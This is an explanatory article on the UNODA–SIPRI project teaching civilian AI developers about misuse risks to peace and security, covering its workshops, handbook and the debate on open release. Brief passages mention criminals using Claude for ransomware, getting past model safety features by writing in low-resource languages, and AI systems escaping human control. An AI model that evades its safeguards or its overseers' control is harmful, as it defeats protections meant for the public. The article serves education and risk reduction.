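# The UNODA–SIPRI Project on Responsible AI Innovation for Peace and Security

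## What is the project, and why was it set up?

"Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security" was an education and outreach project funded by the European Union that ran from early 2023 to 31 March 2026. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that works on disarmament and arms control, carried it out with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute founded in 1966 that publishes research and data on conflict and weapons. Disarmament bodies mostly talk to diplomats and defence ministries, but this project was for people who build AI for civilian purposes. Its purpose was to explain how others might misuse that work and what developers could do about it while the work was still in progress.

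### Basic terms

UNODA and SIPRI called their audience the civilian AI community. The project's final report, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), includes in this community the people and organisations from companies, universities and civil society who research, develop or deploy AI in the civilian domain. This covers a doctoral student who trains a translation model and a firm that sells camera drones to farmers, but not an engineer who designs missile guidance.

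Misuse means deliberately using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. In August 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to run parts of ransomware operations, including choosing which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. Misuse is intentional, unlike an accident such as a chatbot inventing facts. The final report, by Boulanin and colleagues, also discusses accidents and slow social effects such as job losses, so it covers more than the project's mandate, which named only misuse and diversion.

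Diversion occurs when civilian technology or knowledge passes to users or purposes it was not meant for. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, described the planned project in *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), which gives the example of the armed group ISIS putting weapons on recreational drones in Syria. A hobby drone that ends up with an armed group has been diverted, and once the group arms it, it has also been misused. A manufacturer's opposition may do little to prevent such uses. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed the weaponisation of its products, but armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

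Dual-use has a narrow and a broad sense. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to convey that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms control and export control still use it narrowly, for technology with both civilian and military uses. For example, a film crew and an army could both use software that lets a drone follow a moving car. In the broad sense, a technology is dual-use if its developers intended it for a good purpose but it could also have a harmful use, whether or not that use is military.

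An episode from Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election fits only the broad sense. During the pre-election media silence, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He denied that it was genuine. He lost the election, but researchers still dispute whether the recording decided the result. The project used the broad sense from the start. Its founding document mentions deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in disinformation campaigns before it mentions drones.

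The proposed remedy was responsible innovation, in which developers identify the possible risks and benefits of their work, estimate how likely and how large each one is, and use these estimates to guide or limit the design before anyone can use the product. For example, a laboratory might build a generative model to suggest new medicines. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed that generative AI could also design new toxic molecules. A laboratory practising responsible innovation would consider this risk early on and might then restrict access to the model.

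European writers often say "responsible research and innovation" to distinguish fundamental science from product development; the project's final report uses "responsible innovation" for both. Boulanin and colleagues recommend the approach because it is a method rather than a list of rules, so it suits any AI system and any kind of risk. They also acknowledge that people who look for only one set of risks will not automatically deal with the others. A team that checks its product carefully for bias but has never thought about war or election interference will probably miss both of those risks. UNODA and SIPRI wanted to fill that gap.

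### Where the idea came from

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched an agenda for disarmament at the University of Geneva on 24 May 2018. According to SIPRI's *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*, he identified responsible innovation that year as a way for universities, companies and governments to work on reducing the risks of new technologies.

Before the project's launch, Guterres had listed several possible responses, according to *UN Secretary-General Discusses Maximizing Security Benefits of Technology, Mitigating Dangers*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). They included industry self-regulation, such as codes of conduct to promote responsible innovation, national legal reviews of weapons, political declarations, and binding international instruments if necessary. Responsible innovation was among the voluntary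 options, and the later project also took a voluntary approach.

SIPRI took up the idea in November 2020 with *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020), which explored how responsible research and innovation could help with the humanitarian and strategic risks of military AI. It advised arms control specialists to engage universities and companies by building on existing responsible AI initiatives and on export control and compliance systems. The concern was still how armed forces would use AI. Two years later, the method was the same, but the main concern had become the possible misuse of civilian work by others.

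UNODA had run small pilots with students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to test ways of getting them to think about the wider impact of their work and engage with experts from other fields.

The two organisations then worked together in 2022, with funding from the Republic of Korea, on what UNODA's *It's a wrap! A year of responsible innovation in AI for disarmament* (2022) describes as their first global project on the subject. Young postgraduates from around the world attended a week of online workshops, where they worked through scenarios and learned basic disarmament concepts. UNODA and SIPRI also published an article about how the AI community overlooks peace and security in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They tested teaching materials with young practitioners before releasing them as factsheets,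 slide decks and animated presentations. When UNODA announced the end of this work on 21 December 2022, the EU had already agreed to fund a larger project.

### The argument of 2022

The European External Action Service thought the misuse of civilian AI had received less attention than lethal autonomous weapons, which arms control specialists had taken up as a major concern. It doubted that existing arms control and diplomatic efforts could deal with this misuse.

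Civilian AI needs separate treatment partly because it is a general enabling technology, and actors with bad intentions can repurpose civilian research "relatively easily". Drones can be repurposed too, as ISIS had shown, but they are physical objects. Algorithms and data have no physical form and change fast, which makes their transfer hard to control. Customs officers who can open a crate have no equivalent check for a file that a researcher has posted online.

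Private companies lead AI development and need to protect their proprietary algorithms, which makes the problem worse because governments cannot simply expect to inspect them. The worldwide availability of people and equipment able to repurpose the technology adds to the problem.

If states cannot reliably stop the technology from being exported, it makes sense to turn to the people who make it. Vincent Boulanin, who led the project at SIPRI, said in SIPRI's launch announcement that AI developers understand the technology best and so "can serve as a first line of defence". But education was needed because, in the External Action Service's view, people in civilian AI were "too often unaware" of what diversion and misuse of their work could mean for international peace and security, or hesitated to join the discussions arms control specialists were already having.

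The service wanted that education to include students above all. It wrote that earlier work by UNODA and SIPRI had identified STEM students as central to any effective effort because they were still learning about AI in class. The argument for focusing on students is that they will build the next systems, and habits may be easier to form before a career than during it. Any benefit would take time, since a master's student has no say over what the companies leading AI development release. Charles Ovink, who led the project at UNODA, called the next generation the priority for "the broadest and most sustainable impact possible". The project was also designed to include industry.

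The project took its premise, that practitioners were unaware, from earlier work. According to UNODA's web page for the project, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, prior work by the two organisations "established" this. The sources give little evidence for it. The External Action Service gave no survey, figure or citation for the claim, and its only footnote lists assessment methods and responsible AI initiatives. UNODA's account of the 2022 project covers workshops, an article and teaching materials, but mentions no survey.

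The premise is still plausible. In the 2025 report, Boulanin and colleagues trace the problem to the culture of the field. Civilian AI took its norms largely from computer science, which had less experience of dual-use questions, and its members had little history of thinking about peace and security outside direct military contracts. Those who worried about harm focused on algorithmic discrimination or lost jobs. Many assumed that only military AI could affect international security. None of these documents measures how many people this described in 2022. UNODA still described the technical community as "often unaware" in *Doing Innovation Responsibly*, an event announcement from late in the project.

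### What the EU approved

The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, adopted Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269 on 18 November 2022 under the common foreign and security policy, through which EU governments act together abroad. As legal background, the Council cited its 2016 global strategy, a 2018 European Commission paper on AI, and its 2018 strategy against illicit firearms, in which the EU had promised to support technology that would reduce the risks of diversion.

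The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) states that the objective is to "support greater engagement" of the civilian AI community in reducing the risks that diversion and misuse of its work may pose to international peace and security. UNODA and SIPRI were to help people understand how decisions about developing and releasing AI research can raise or lower those risks, and to promote the processes, methods and tools of responsible innovation.

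The Council set aside EUR 1,782,285.71 over three years. The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, was responsible for the decision. UNODA did the technical work with SIPRI's support and signed the contribution agreement, the funding contract, with the European Commission, which supervised the spending.

UNODA and SIPRI also had to write joint reports every quarter. The High Representative used these reports to update the Council, and the Council based its own evaluation on them, so it judged the project largely on the accounts of the two organisations that ran it. The decision does not require an outside evaluator, although the project document provided for surveys of workshop participants before and after the activities.

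The project was "not intended to establish any new standards, principles or regulation", or otherwise to enter areas that belong to the member states. This limit presumably reassured governments that a UN office would not use their money to make rules. It also suited the project's method, since the External Action Service had described responsible innovation as a form of self-governance.

That left UNODA and SIPRI free to teach, bring people together and publish guidance. They could explain existing international law and export controls, and point engineers to tools such as the IEEE's recommended practice for assessing how an AI system affects human well-being. They could not write their own standard, certify a product or oblige a company to change anything. They could still give policy advice, and the final report includes non-binding recommendations for governments and companies.

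The Council annexed a detailed project document to the decision. The English phrases "too often unaware" and "relatively easily" come from the version that accompanied the proposal of 26 October 2022. The Polish edition of the decision, the Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2022/2269* (2022), contains the full annex as adopted, which matches that version in argument, activities and planned duration.

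### Design and dates

The plan had three strands, each of which the project document confusingly calls a "project" of its own.

- **Materials:** UNODA and SIPRI would produce a handbook, a podcast series and a blog series for AI practitioners, meaning anyone who does technical work on AI, from students to product developers.
- **Education:** they would hold workshops with university teachers and students from several world regions, and develop exercises that other teachers could reuse.
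- **Wider dialogue:** they would bring together AI experts, companies and arms control specialists in a series of meetings, and publish a report on the results.

The materials would supply the content for the workshops and dialogues, and the organisers would revise them in the light of what participants said.

An advisory board of AI experts gave guidance but could not make decisions. Its members were professors Raja Chatila, Frank Dignum, Edson Prestes, Ludovic Righetti and Julia Stoyanovich, together with Abhishek Gupta of the Boston Consulting Group, who died before the project ended.

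UNODA and SIPRI launched the project in early 2023 as a three-year initiative. The EU's support was originally due to end 36 months after the contribution agreement was signed. On 17 October 2025, UNODA asked for an extension at no extra cost, mainly because participants from the Global South were finding it harder to get visas. The Council of the European Union agreed on 11 December, a month after the final report came out. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the support to 39 months, ending on 31 March 2026, which implies that the agreement was signed around the turn of 2022–23.

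## What did the project do with students, teachers and companies?

UNODA and SIPRI ran five workshops for graduate students and about twenty other meetings with teachers, companies and outside experts. The workshops have the most complete public record. They were small, and the organisers chose the students from a pool of applicants.

### The student workshops

The first workshop took place in Malmö, Sweden, on 16 and 17 November 2023, in collaboration with Malmö University and Umeå University. SIPRI (2023) reported 24 participants from 17 countries, including Bangladesh, Ecuador, India and the United States. SIPRI experts led the workshop, and professors from the two universities took part.

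The project partnered with Tallinn University of Technology for its second workshop, held in Estonia on 14 and 15 February 2024. Only 18 students took part, but they came from 13 countries. SIPRI (2024) lists Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and the Philippines among them.

The Lisbon workshop of 6 and 7 June 2024 also had 18 participants, this time from 11 countries, including Brazil, Syria and Viet Nam. Eight were women and ten were men, according to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), a running log of the project's events. The partners were Instituto Superior Técnico, the University of Lisbon's engineering school, and INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute. The workshop took place at the school's Oeiras campus in Porto Salvo, outside the city, according to INESC-ID's notice, *Educational Workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security*.

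The Brussels workshop followed on 20 and 21 November 2024, at the AI Experience Centre of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. UNODA published the call for applicants, but neither UNODA nor SIPRI appears to have published an attendance figure. The workshop evidently went ahead, because Boulanin and colleagues count five in-person workshops for graduate students, and the total is five only if Brussels is included.

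The last event, in New York in May 2025, had a different format. It began on 7 May with a tour of New York University's robotics centre and a panel discussion for AI practitioners, academics and diplomats. Researchers and educators as well as students then attended a two-day workshop at the university's Tandon School of Engineering and at UN Headquarters. On the first day they discussed how to cover dual-use risks in technical courses. On the second they met policymakers, including Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, and Maritza Chan Valverde, who chaired the General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament. SIPRI said the aim was to bridge the gap between technical experts, academics and policy representatives. The university's centres, working with UNODA and SIPRI, also put on a talk for a non-technical audience about how large language models work and why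 they hallucinate.

Two members of the project's advisory board, Righetti and Stoyanovich, were already professors at the university, and NYU Tandon describes Righetti as a longtime research collaborator of Boulanin.

Three of the four European workshops had 60 participants in total. Attendance at the fourth, in Brussels, is unknown, but if it was close to the average of the others, about 80 students attended the four workshops. That is a tiny share of the people who study AI, though the 2022 plan treated the workshops partly as trials of activities that other teachers could copy.

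### A two-day workshop, step by step

The Brussels call was open to master's and doctoral students in AI, robotics and related subjects at universities in Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia, Oceania, and Central and South America. Students applied through an online form. They needed no background in AI ethics or international security, and there was no homework. The organisers selected students based on motivation and sought a mix of regions, genders, disciplines and career plans. The project paid for travel and accommodation for students who did not live locally.

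The project chose people for their motivation, and students who volunteer two days for the subject are probably not typical of the unaware practitioners it wanted to reach. Requiring no prior knowledge let in curious beginners, but it could not attract people with no interest in the subject.

The two days in Tallinn combined interactive seminars, live polls and scenario exercises. The closest thing to a detailed programme is UNODA's *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025), a set of model slides for other teachers that divides the subject into three sessions.

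Early in the first session, students form groups of four or five and spend 15 minutes finding examples of how AI could undermine peace and security, which they then present to the room. The slides prompt them to consider people's needs and rights as well as wars between states. Students then discuss whether someone could misuse their own research, what would make that easy or difficult, and whether the risk comes from how they develop the work or how they release it. For example, a student who trains drones to find lost hikers might decide that the research is safe enough in the laboratory, but that publishing the model would help anyone who wanted to hunt people.

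The second session is about governance. Students discuss who makes the rules for AI and whether the field is a "Wild West". The answer in the slides is "Not really", followed by the distinction between binding law, non-binding agreements and self-regulation. The session ends with how developers could contribute through their expertise, their own actions and advocacy.

In the third session, students learn to assess a risk in three steps:

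1. They map what could go wrong.
2. They decide how to treat the risk. They can accept it, reduce it, avoid it by stopping development, or transfer the problem to others. The slides call acceptance unlikely when the risk concerns peace and security.
3. They work out what they could do as researchers or engineers. This could be a technical fix or a change in how they release the work. They also consider when to raise the problem with peers, their institution or the government.

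The workshops in Tallinn and Lisbon also included a red-team and blue-team exercise, in which one team looks for ways to misuse a technology and the other looks for ways to prevent that misuse. At AI companies, red-teaming usually means attacking a real model to find its weaknesses. UNODA describes the Tallinn exercise as "scenario-based", so the students presumably worked from an imagined case instead.

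Suppose the case is a company that sells drones for inspecting crops. The red team might suggest that an armed group could buy them through a farm it controls. The blue team could respond with checks on unusual orders and software that stops the drones from flying near certain sites, and the red team would then look for a way around both. This is useful practice because developers spend most of their time thinking about how customers are supposed to use a product.

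Participants also did their own risk assessments and challenged each other's ideas. Those who completed the workshop received a certificate of participation from the United Nations. The call mentions no test, so the certificate doesn't show how much they learned.

Negishi (2023), who took part in the Malmö workshop, lists four of its topics in a short online post, *Attended an educational workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security*: how developing and releasing AI can create risks, how to reduce them, what responsible innovation is, and possible risk scenarios. These closely match the later slides, so the course outline seems to have changed little. The post gives no opinion of the workshop, though Negishi planned to write a longer one.

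### Roundtables with teachers

The original plan put teachers and students together in the regional workshops. UNODA and SIPRI also held four separate roundtables for professors and other faculty. They timed the ones in Lisbon and Brussels to coincide with AI conferences, which presumably made it easier to find participants.

The Lisbon roundtable took place on 5 June 2024, after the TAILOR conference on trustworthy AI and the day before the student workshop. AI experts, curriculum specialists and people who work on governance discussed how to include responsible innovation and AI ethics in the training of future practitioners. They met under the Chatham House Rule, so participants and organisers could repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. SIPRI's account (2024) gives the topics and stresses collaboration and dialogue, but does not describe any course or teaching method that the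 group recommended.

The two-hour Brussels roundtable took place on 19 November 2024, again the day before the student workshop. It was part of a conference run by FARI, a Brussels AI institute. According to FARI's *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners* (2024), the purpose was to examine how degrees could include formal training in responsible innovation for students heading for careers in AI. Professors, researchers and curriculum developers could compare existing good practice and look for gaps.

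The project may reach more students through teachers than through its own workshops. A lecturer who adopts one of the exercises can use it with a new class every year, while each workshop reached only 18 or 24 students. But it is unclear from the accounts of the two roundtables how many teachers attended or whether any later changed a course.

### Dialogues with experts and companies

Before they taught any students, UNODA and SIPRI brought together 15 outside AI experts from industry, universities, civil society and governance on 13 and 14 September 2023. The group discussed which trends in AI research might create risks for peace and security and how responsible innovation could reduce them. UNODA and SIPRI planned to hold such dialogues several times a year and to use them to consider whether the experts could form a network that would outlast the project.

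The organisers opened some discussions to the public. In one, in May 2024, Eleonore Pauwels, Rik Bleijs and Clarissa Rios discussed what the AI community could learn from the biotechnology industry about preventing misuse, as well as the risks that arise where AI and biotechnology converge. Biotechnology is a sensible comparison because it has dealt with dual-use problems for decades. Many companies that make DNA to order screen both the customer and the requested sequence. AI developers could check their customers in a similar way if they sell access to a model, but not once they have released it for anyone to download.

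More than 60 people attended another panel on 18 October 2024, held alongside a meeting of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory disputed the idea that innovation is inherently fragile or beneficial, and argued that robust regulatory standards should guide AI development. The panellists agreed that regulatory oversight was necessary, although the project's mandate ruled out new regulation.

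Much less is public about the meetings with companies. Boulanin and colleagues report six closed-door roundtables with the private sector. The European External Action Service planned for these to cover why international security matters to companies, the laws that apply to AI around the world, and what companies could learn from the biological and chemical industries. It also planned discussions of how firms could add misuse risks to their existing compliance programmes and what incentives they might have to do so.

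Boulanin and colleagues do not name the companies at these roundtables, although they say the project consulted small and medium-sized firms. Privacy probably made people more willing to talk about weaknesses in their own products. It also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the roundtables, since a discussion with the companies that build the most powerful models would be very different from one with small firms that adapt them.

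### Plan and delivery

| Activity | Planned in 2022 | Reported in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | Four regional and one international, for educators and students | Five in person, aimed at graduate students |
| Dialogues with experts | Up to nine, two of them public | Seven dialogues and two public panels |
| Company roundtables | Up to six | Six |
| Faculty roundtables | None listed separately | Four |

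By these numbers, UNODA and SIPRI did everything they had planned and added the faculty roundtables. Boulanin and colleagues also thank more than 200 experts who contributed at different stages. Their event totals cover 2022 to 2025, but the project started in early 2023, so they may include a few meetings from the earlier work.

### Geographic reach and the visa problem

The project followed its plan less closely on geography. The organisers were supposed to hold each regional workshop with one university in the EU and a "high-profile university" from another region (Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, or Asia and the Pacific). The plan did not require the workshops to take place outside Europe, but the announcements for the first four name only European partners.

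UNODA and SIPRI therefore brought together an international group mainly by recruiting students individually. This let participants meet a varied group of peers, but it was a less effective way to spread the teaching. A partner university in Kenya or Brazil could have repeated the exercises with its own students, which a single master's student would find much harder to arrange after going home.

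Recruitment also reached some regions better than others. Three workshops have country lists, and China and India appear in all three. The lists name three Latin American countries, Ecuador, Mexico and Brazil. Egypt is the only African country named, although the Malmö list omits two of the 17 countries represented there. The lists do not show how many participants travelled from those countries and how many were already studying in Europe.

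Many students from the Global South would need visas to attend the workshops, which were held in Europe and the United States. INESC-ID's notice gave 29 May 2024 as the registration deadline for the workshop that began on 6 June. European consulates normally have 15 days to decide on a short-stay visa, so a student who needed one and registered near the deadline was unlikely to arrive in time.

When UNODA requested the extension, it cited visa problems among the causes of "substantial challenges in ensuring appropriate diversity". The Council of the European Union's decision does not include the number of people who missed an event or the countries that refused them visas. All five workshops were already over when UNODA made the request. It was to use the extension for an additional activity in the Global South, where it would share the project's results and train people in the civilian AI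 and policy communities. Holding the activity there would spare many participants the trip to Europe or New York.

The Council did not name a country, host or date for this activity. Its approval left less than four months to hold the event before the project ended on 31 March 2026.

There appears to be no public record that the activity took place. In March 2026, UNODA's event log had no entry later than August 2025. This is weak evidence that the activity did not happen, because the log also omits talks that UNODA gave in Seoul and at Princeton in autumn 2025 and announced on a separate page. The activity may have gone ahead without an announcement, in which case its location, partners and number of participants are unknown.

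## What do the handbook and other materials teach?

UNODA published the project's main textbook, *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025), on 31 July 2025. Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer wrote it to give AI practitioners the basic knowledge they need to understand, evaluate and reduce the risk that others will divert or misuse their work. They meant it for both teachers planning a course and people reading alone. According to Ovink's *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, the last post on the project's blog, AI experts, academics and doctoral students met to review and validate the text.

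The handbook's 75-page paperback edition has an 18-page chapter called *The governance of AI and international peace and security*, followed by a 21-page practical chapter, *Responsible innovation for peace and security – a how-to guide*. Ovink writes that the handbook includes a framework and tool for managing risk. The project's authors also explain risk management in their slides, final report and articles, with examples from elections, wars and robotics.

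### How civilian AI becomes a security risk

In the final report, Boulanin and colleagues sort the risks by cause, type of AI (general-purpose or specialised), where the harm occurs (politics, computer networks or the physical world) and how well established they are. They focus on cause, which can be misuse, accident or the wider effects of AI on society.

They give one example of misuse for each place where harm occurs. The political example is the fake recording from Slovakia's 2023 election. A Russia-friendly candidate won, and the episode came to look like a blueprint for election interference, although nobody firmly established that Russia was directly involved in making the recording. The example from computer networks is the ransomware run with Claude. The physical example is commercial drones such as DJI's, which increasingly have AI features that let them navigate on their own and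 follow people or objects.

People can misuse almost anything, as Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge with the example of Toyota, whose pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of ISIS about ten years earlier. They argue that AI differs in three ways. It lowers the barrier to sophisticated attacks, so that people without technical skills can make a deepfake or carry out a cyberattack. It lets them work on a much larger scale, for example by producing far more propaganda. It might also create new ways to cause harm.

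The evidence for the first difference is good. A skilled audio editor could have forged a politician's voice long before 2023, but now almost anyone can. The evidence for the third difference is weaker, because the example given is the toxic-molecule experiment, and designing a molecule on a computer is far from making a weapon.

The drone example also shows a problem with the project's definition of misuse, which depends on what a technology's makers wanted. If DJI opposes all combat use, then Ukrainian soldiers who defend their country with its drones are misusing them, as ISIS did. In *Reducing AI misuse risks*, another post on the project's blog, Brockmann writes that people do not generally count military use as misuse in itself, but that certain military uses of a product sold for civilian purposes may count. Developers therefore need to decide which uses they object to before they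 can assess the risk of misuse.

Accidents can happen when an AI system fails, such as when a chatbot invents facts. One invented fact rarely threatens peace, but if enough of them accumulate online, people may stop trusting any information, including their government's. Boulanin and colleagues worry about what would happen if a cyberattack then paralysed a country and the public demanded action against a state that might not be responsible. Accidents can also happen when a system works well. Boulanin and colleagues say social media algorithms were so good at finding content users liked that they deepened political polarisation. They also discuss AI systems that escape human control, which in 2025 they classed as a speculative and highly contested risk.

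Structural risks come from the progress of AI as a whole. Automation could cause unemployment and unrest, and people who rely on AI for their thinking could lose skills and become easier to manipulate. Mining for AI hardware could lead to conflict over land and water. Because training data is so heavily in English, people can get around a model's safety features by writing in languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

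Boulanin and colleagues believe responsible innovation could prevent or reduce most of these risks. This is more plausible for misuse than for structural risks, because a developer can decide not to publish a model but has little influence over cobalt mines or unemployment.

### A worked example

UNODA's teaching slides give students two formulas for risk. One is likelihood times impact. The other is hazard times exposure times vulnerability, so the risk is greater when a danger can reach many people and they have little protection. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) is the fullest application to a particular field. The article was written with support from the project's EU funding, and *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* first published it in December 2025.

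The following imaginary case illustrates their method. A doctoral student has built software that lets a drone recognise and follow a person. Rescue teams could use it to find lost hikers, and farmers could use it to keep drones at a safe distance from workers. The student must decide what to publish and who should have access.

**Identify.** The student first asks what could go wrong. This is easy, since software that follows a hiker can also follow a protester or a soldier. It is harder to estimate how likely such misuse is. Righetti and Boulanin advise researchers to consider how mature the work is and in what form they plan to release it. A tested package with clear instructions takes far less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper, and even experts can fail to get poorly documented code working. The student also considers who might be harmed, whether the harm would happen once or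 repeatedly, and whether it would follow directly from the misuse or only later.

**Evaluate.** Righetti and Boulanin suggest scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplying them. The student might arrive at these invented scores:

| Possible release | Likelihood | Severity | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper describing the method | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Code without the trained model | 2 | 3 | 6 |
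| Tested package with model and instructions | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The package is clearly high-risk, but the other two results are confusing because the article's grid and key are inconsistent. A score of 3 is medium in the grid but low in the key. A score of 6 is high in the grid but falls in both the medium and high ranges in the key. The student could conclude that the paper needs either no precautions or several.

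The numbers are also guesses. Righetti and Boulanin accept that weighing risks and benefits is partly subjective, so they recommend involving people with different views and explaining the conclusion openly. They also want researchers to consider the benefits of publishing, which are not part of the score. The student should also ask how much difference the release would make. If equally good tracking software is already free online, withholding another version would protect few people and might deprive rescue teams of a useful tool.

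To mitigate the risk, the student has several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The student could publish the paper without the details that would help most with misuse. The researchers behind the toxic-molecule experiment did something similar. The student could also give the full package only to rescue organisations that identify themselves and accept terms of use, release a weaker version that detects people but cannot follow them, or release the parts gradually and watch for misuse.

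Some of these measures work badly with open code. Righetti and Boulanin mention geofencing, which stops a drone from operating in certain places, but anyone who can edit the code can remove it. A licence that forbids weapons use may deter a company but probably not an armed group. Gradual release works only if the student starts with the least dangerous part, because nobody can recall files that others have already downloaded.

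The student may also have legal duties, because export controls can apply to software and know-how as well as physical goods. Brockmann points out that countries interpret the exemptions for basic research and public information differently. A university's compliance office can help the student with these rules. Brockmann suggests that compliance offices work with ethics boards, since the two often have no contact. Compliance staff already know how to check customers and assess how close a technology is to practical use, so a university does not need to invent these procedures for AI.

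In this case, a sensible decision would be to publish the paper, share the package with known rescue teams and tell the supervisor about the remaining risk. Another student with the same software could reasonably decide differently.

### The argument about openness

Righetti and Boulanin first made their case in *Navigating the dual use dilemma*, which *IEEE Spectrum* published in June 2025 and UNODA republished on the project's blog. They want most robotics research to stay open. Free papers, code and designs let researchers check each other's results and help people without much money take part. In the longer article, they call closing research off indiscriminately "a very damaging response".

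Righetti and Boulanin also think roboticists have paid too little attention to what people can do with openly shared software and designs. Ukrainian drone makers widely use Betaflight, a free flight-control program, in drones that explode on impact. The Islamic State used open-source software along with commercial drones. A nuclear weapon requires resources that few groups have, but a motivated individual can build a crude robotic weapon from free designs and ordinary parts. They therefore consider harm from open robotics more likely than harm from nuclear or biological research. A single nuclear or biological attack could still be far worse.

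*The Global Security Risks of Open-Source AI Models*, a February 2025 blog post by Segun, extends the concern to AI models in general. Segun, a researcher at the Global Centre on AI Governance, warns that anyone can download and alter an open model, and that regulators may struggle to find someone to hold responsible. He suggests that developers test their models against attacks, build in safeguards and keep the riskiest ones partly closed.

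The post's evidence is weaker than its warning. Segun cites more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content that Tech Against Terrorism collected from terrorists and violent extremists, but acknowledges that they did not necessarily come from open models. Although the material is meant to teach people the difference between open and closed models, a footnote wrongly lists GPT-3 and GPT-4 as open-source. OpenAI had not released the weights of either.

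Hugging Face's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) defends openness more fully. Hugging Face hosts open models and develops LeRobot, an open robotics library, so it has an interest in the outcome. The essay's first main argument is that outsiders can find faults only in systems they can inspect, which is also why cryptographers publish algorithms and invite others to break them. It adds that secrecy would leave regulators and universities dependent on what companies choose to tell them. Its second main argument is that downloading code does not give anyone motors, batteries or a factory, so governments should control the physical steps, as biosecurity specialists do when they screen orders for synthetic DNA.

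The hardware argument is convincing for humanoid robots, which are expensive and hard to build, but much less so for small drones, which shops already sell cheaply and armed groups have been modifying for years. For drones, software that finds and follows a person may be one of the harder parts to obtain.

The argument about inspection is stronger, but inspection doesn't require giving everyone a copy. A laboratory could let independent auditors examine a dangerous package without putting it on a public website. However, someone would have to choose the auditors, and a company might leave out its critics.

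Restrictions can also create security problems between states. Boulanin and colleagues note that open models could help armed forces and malicious groups, but that countries denied access to advanced AI may respond with trade measures or destabilising weapons programmes. China's responses to US restrictions on AI chip exports included a UN resolution criticising multilateral export controls.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practices between developers and countries, and no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposes a tiered system in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

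Righetti and Boulanin propose something similar for robotics, in a plan covering education, incentives, moderation and red lines. Universities would teach dual-use risks in core technical courses, and funders could require a risk assessment. Journals and preprint servers could screen papers for serious dangers, as bioRxiv and medRxiv already do in biology and medicine. Code repositories could ask users of high-risk software to identify themselves and explain what they want it for. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that companies or governments could abuse such checks to close off research, so they want clear rules and community control.

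Agreeing on red lines would be the hardest part. Several robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, have called for regulation against weaponising general-purpose robots. But governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and still disagree widely about what to prohibit. Roboticists might agree more easily on a narrow rule, such as no weapons on general-purpose robots, than on a list of acceptable military uses.

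### The podcast and blog

Boulanin and Ovink hosted a ten-episode podcast, "Responsible AI for Peace", which UNODA announced on 10 October 2023. They presented the first episode themselves. The sixth covers what states can do to prevent misuse, and the other eight each have a guest, according to UNODA's episode guide, *Not so peaceful technology?*.

The linguist Emily Bender discussed the abilities and limits of large language models and the hype around them. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind explained how his company tries to detect AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. Hearing both gives listeners some idea of how differently experts see the technology.

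Other episodes are more relevant to a developer's daily decisions. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics talked about preventing people from turning the company's robots into weapons. Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, an industry organisation, discussed how researchers decide whether to publish data or methods. Her discussion would be useful to the student with the drone software. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which large AI companies co-founded, explained how its members use red-teaming to look for possible misuse. The remaining guests were Eleonore Pauwels on biotechnology, Amandeep Gill on the UN's role and Julia Stoyanovich on university teaching.

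Half of the guests came from companies or industry bodies, and none represented a small company. They could explain what large firms do in practice, but they were also describing their own organisations or members.

The blog has ten posts and was meant to connect people working on responsible AI with arms control specialists. In one post, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem wrote about civil society and about treating peace and security as an ethical value in AI.

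Leonard Günzel builds underwater robots, which researchers paint yellow and armed forces paint grey. In the post *Yellow vs Grey Robots*, he describes how he began to wonder who might use his work after a colleague joked that their partner could paint a finished robot grey and sell it to the military. He had never had to take an ethics course, even at master's level, and fellow students would say that if they didn't build something, someone else would. Günzel wants engineering departments to teach compulsory ethics seminars, partly because engineering students tend to dislike ethics courses and see the subject as separate from their work.

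UNODA also offers five shorter teaching items on its page *Responsible AI and peace and security*. One lists standards, tools and practices for responsible innovation, and the others introduce security risks and the governance of technology. A lecturer with only an hour might find these easier to use than the handbook.

### Promotion and use in universities

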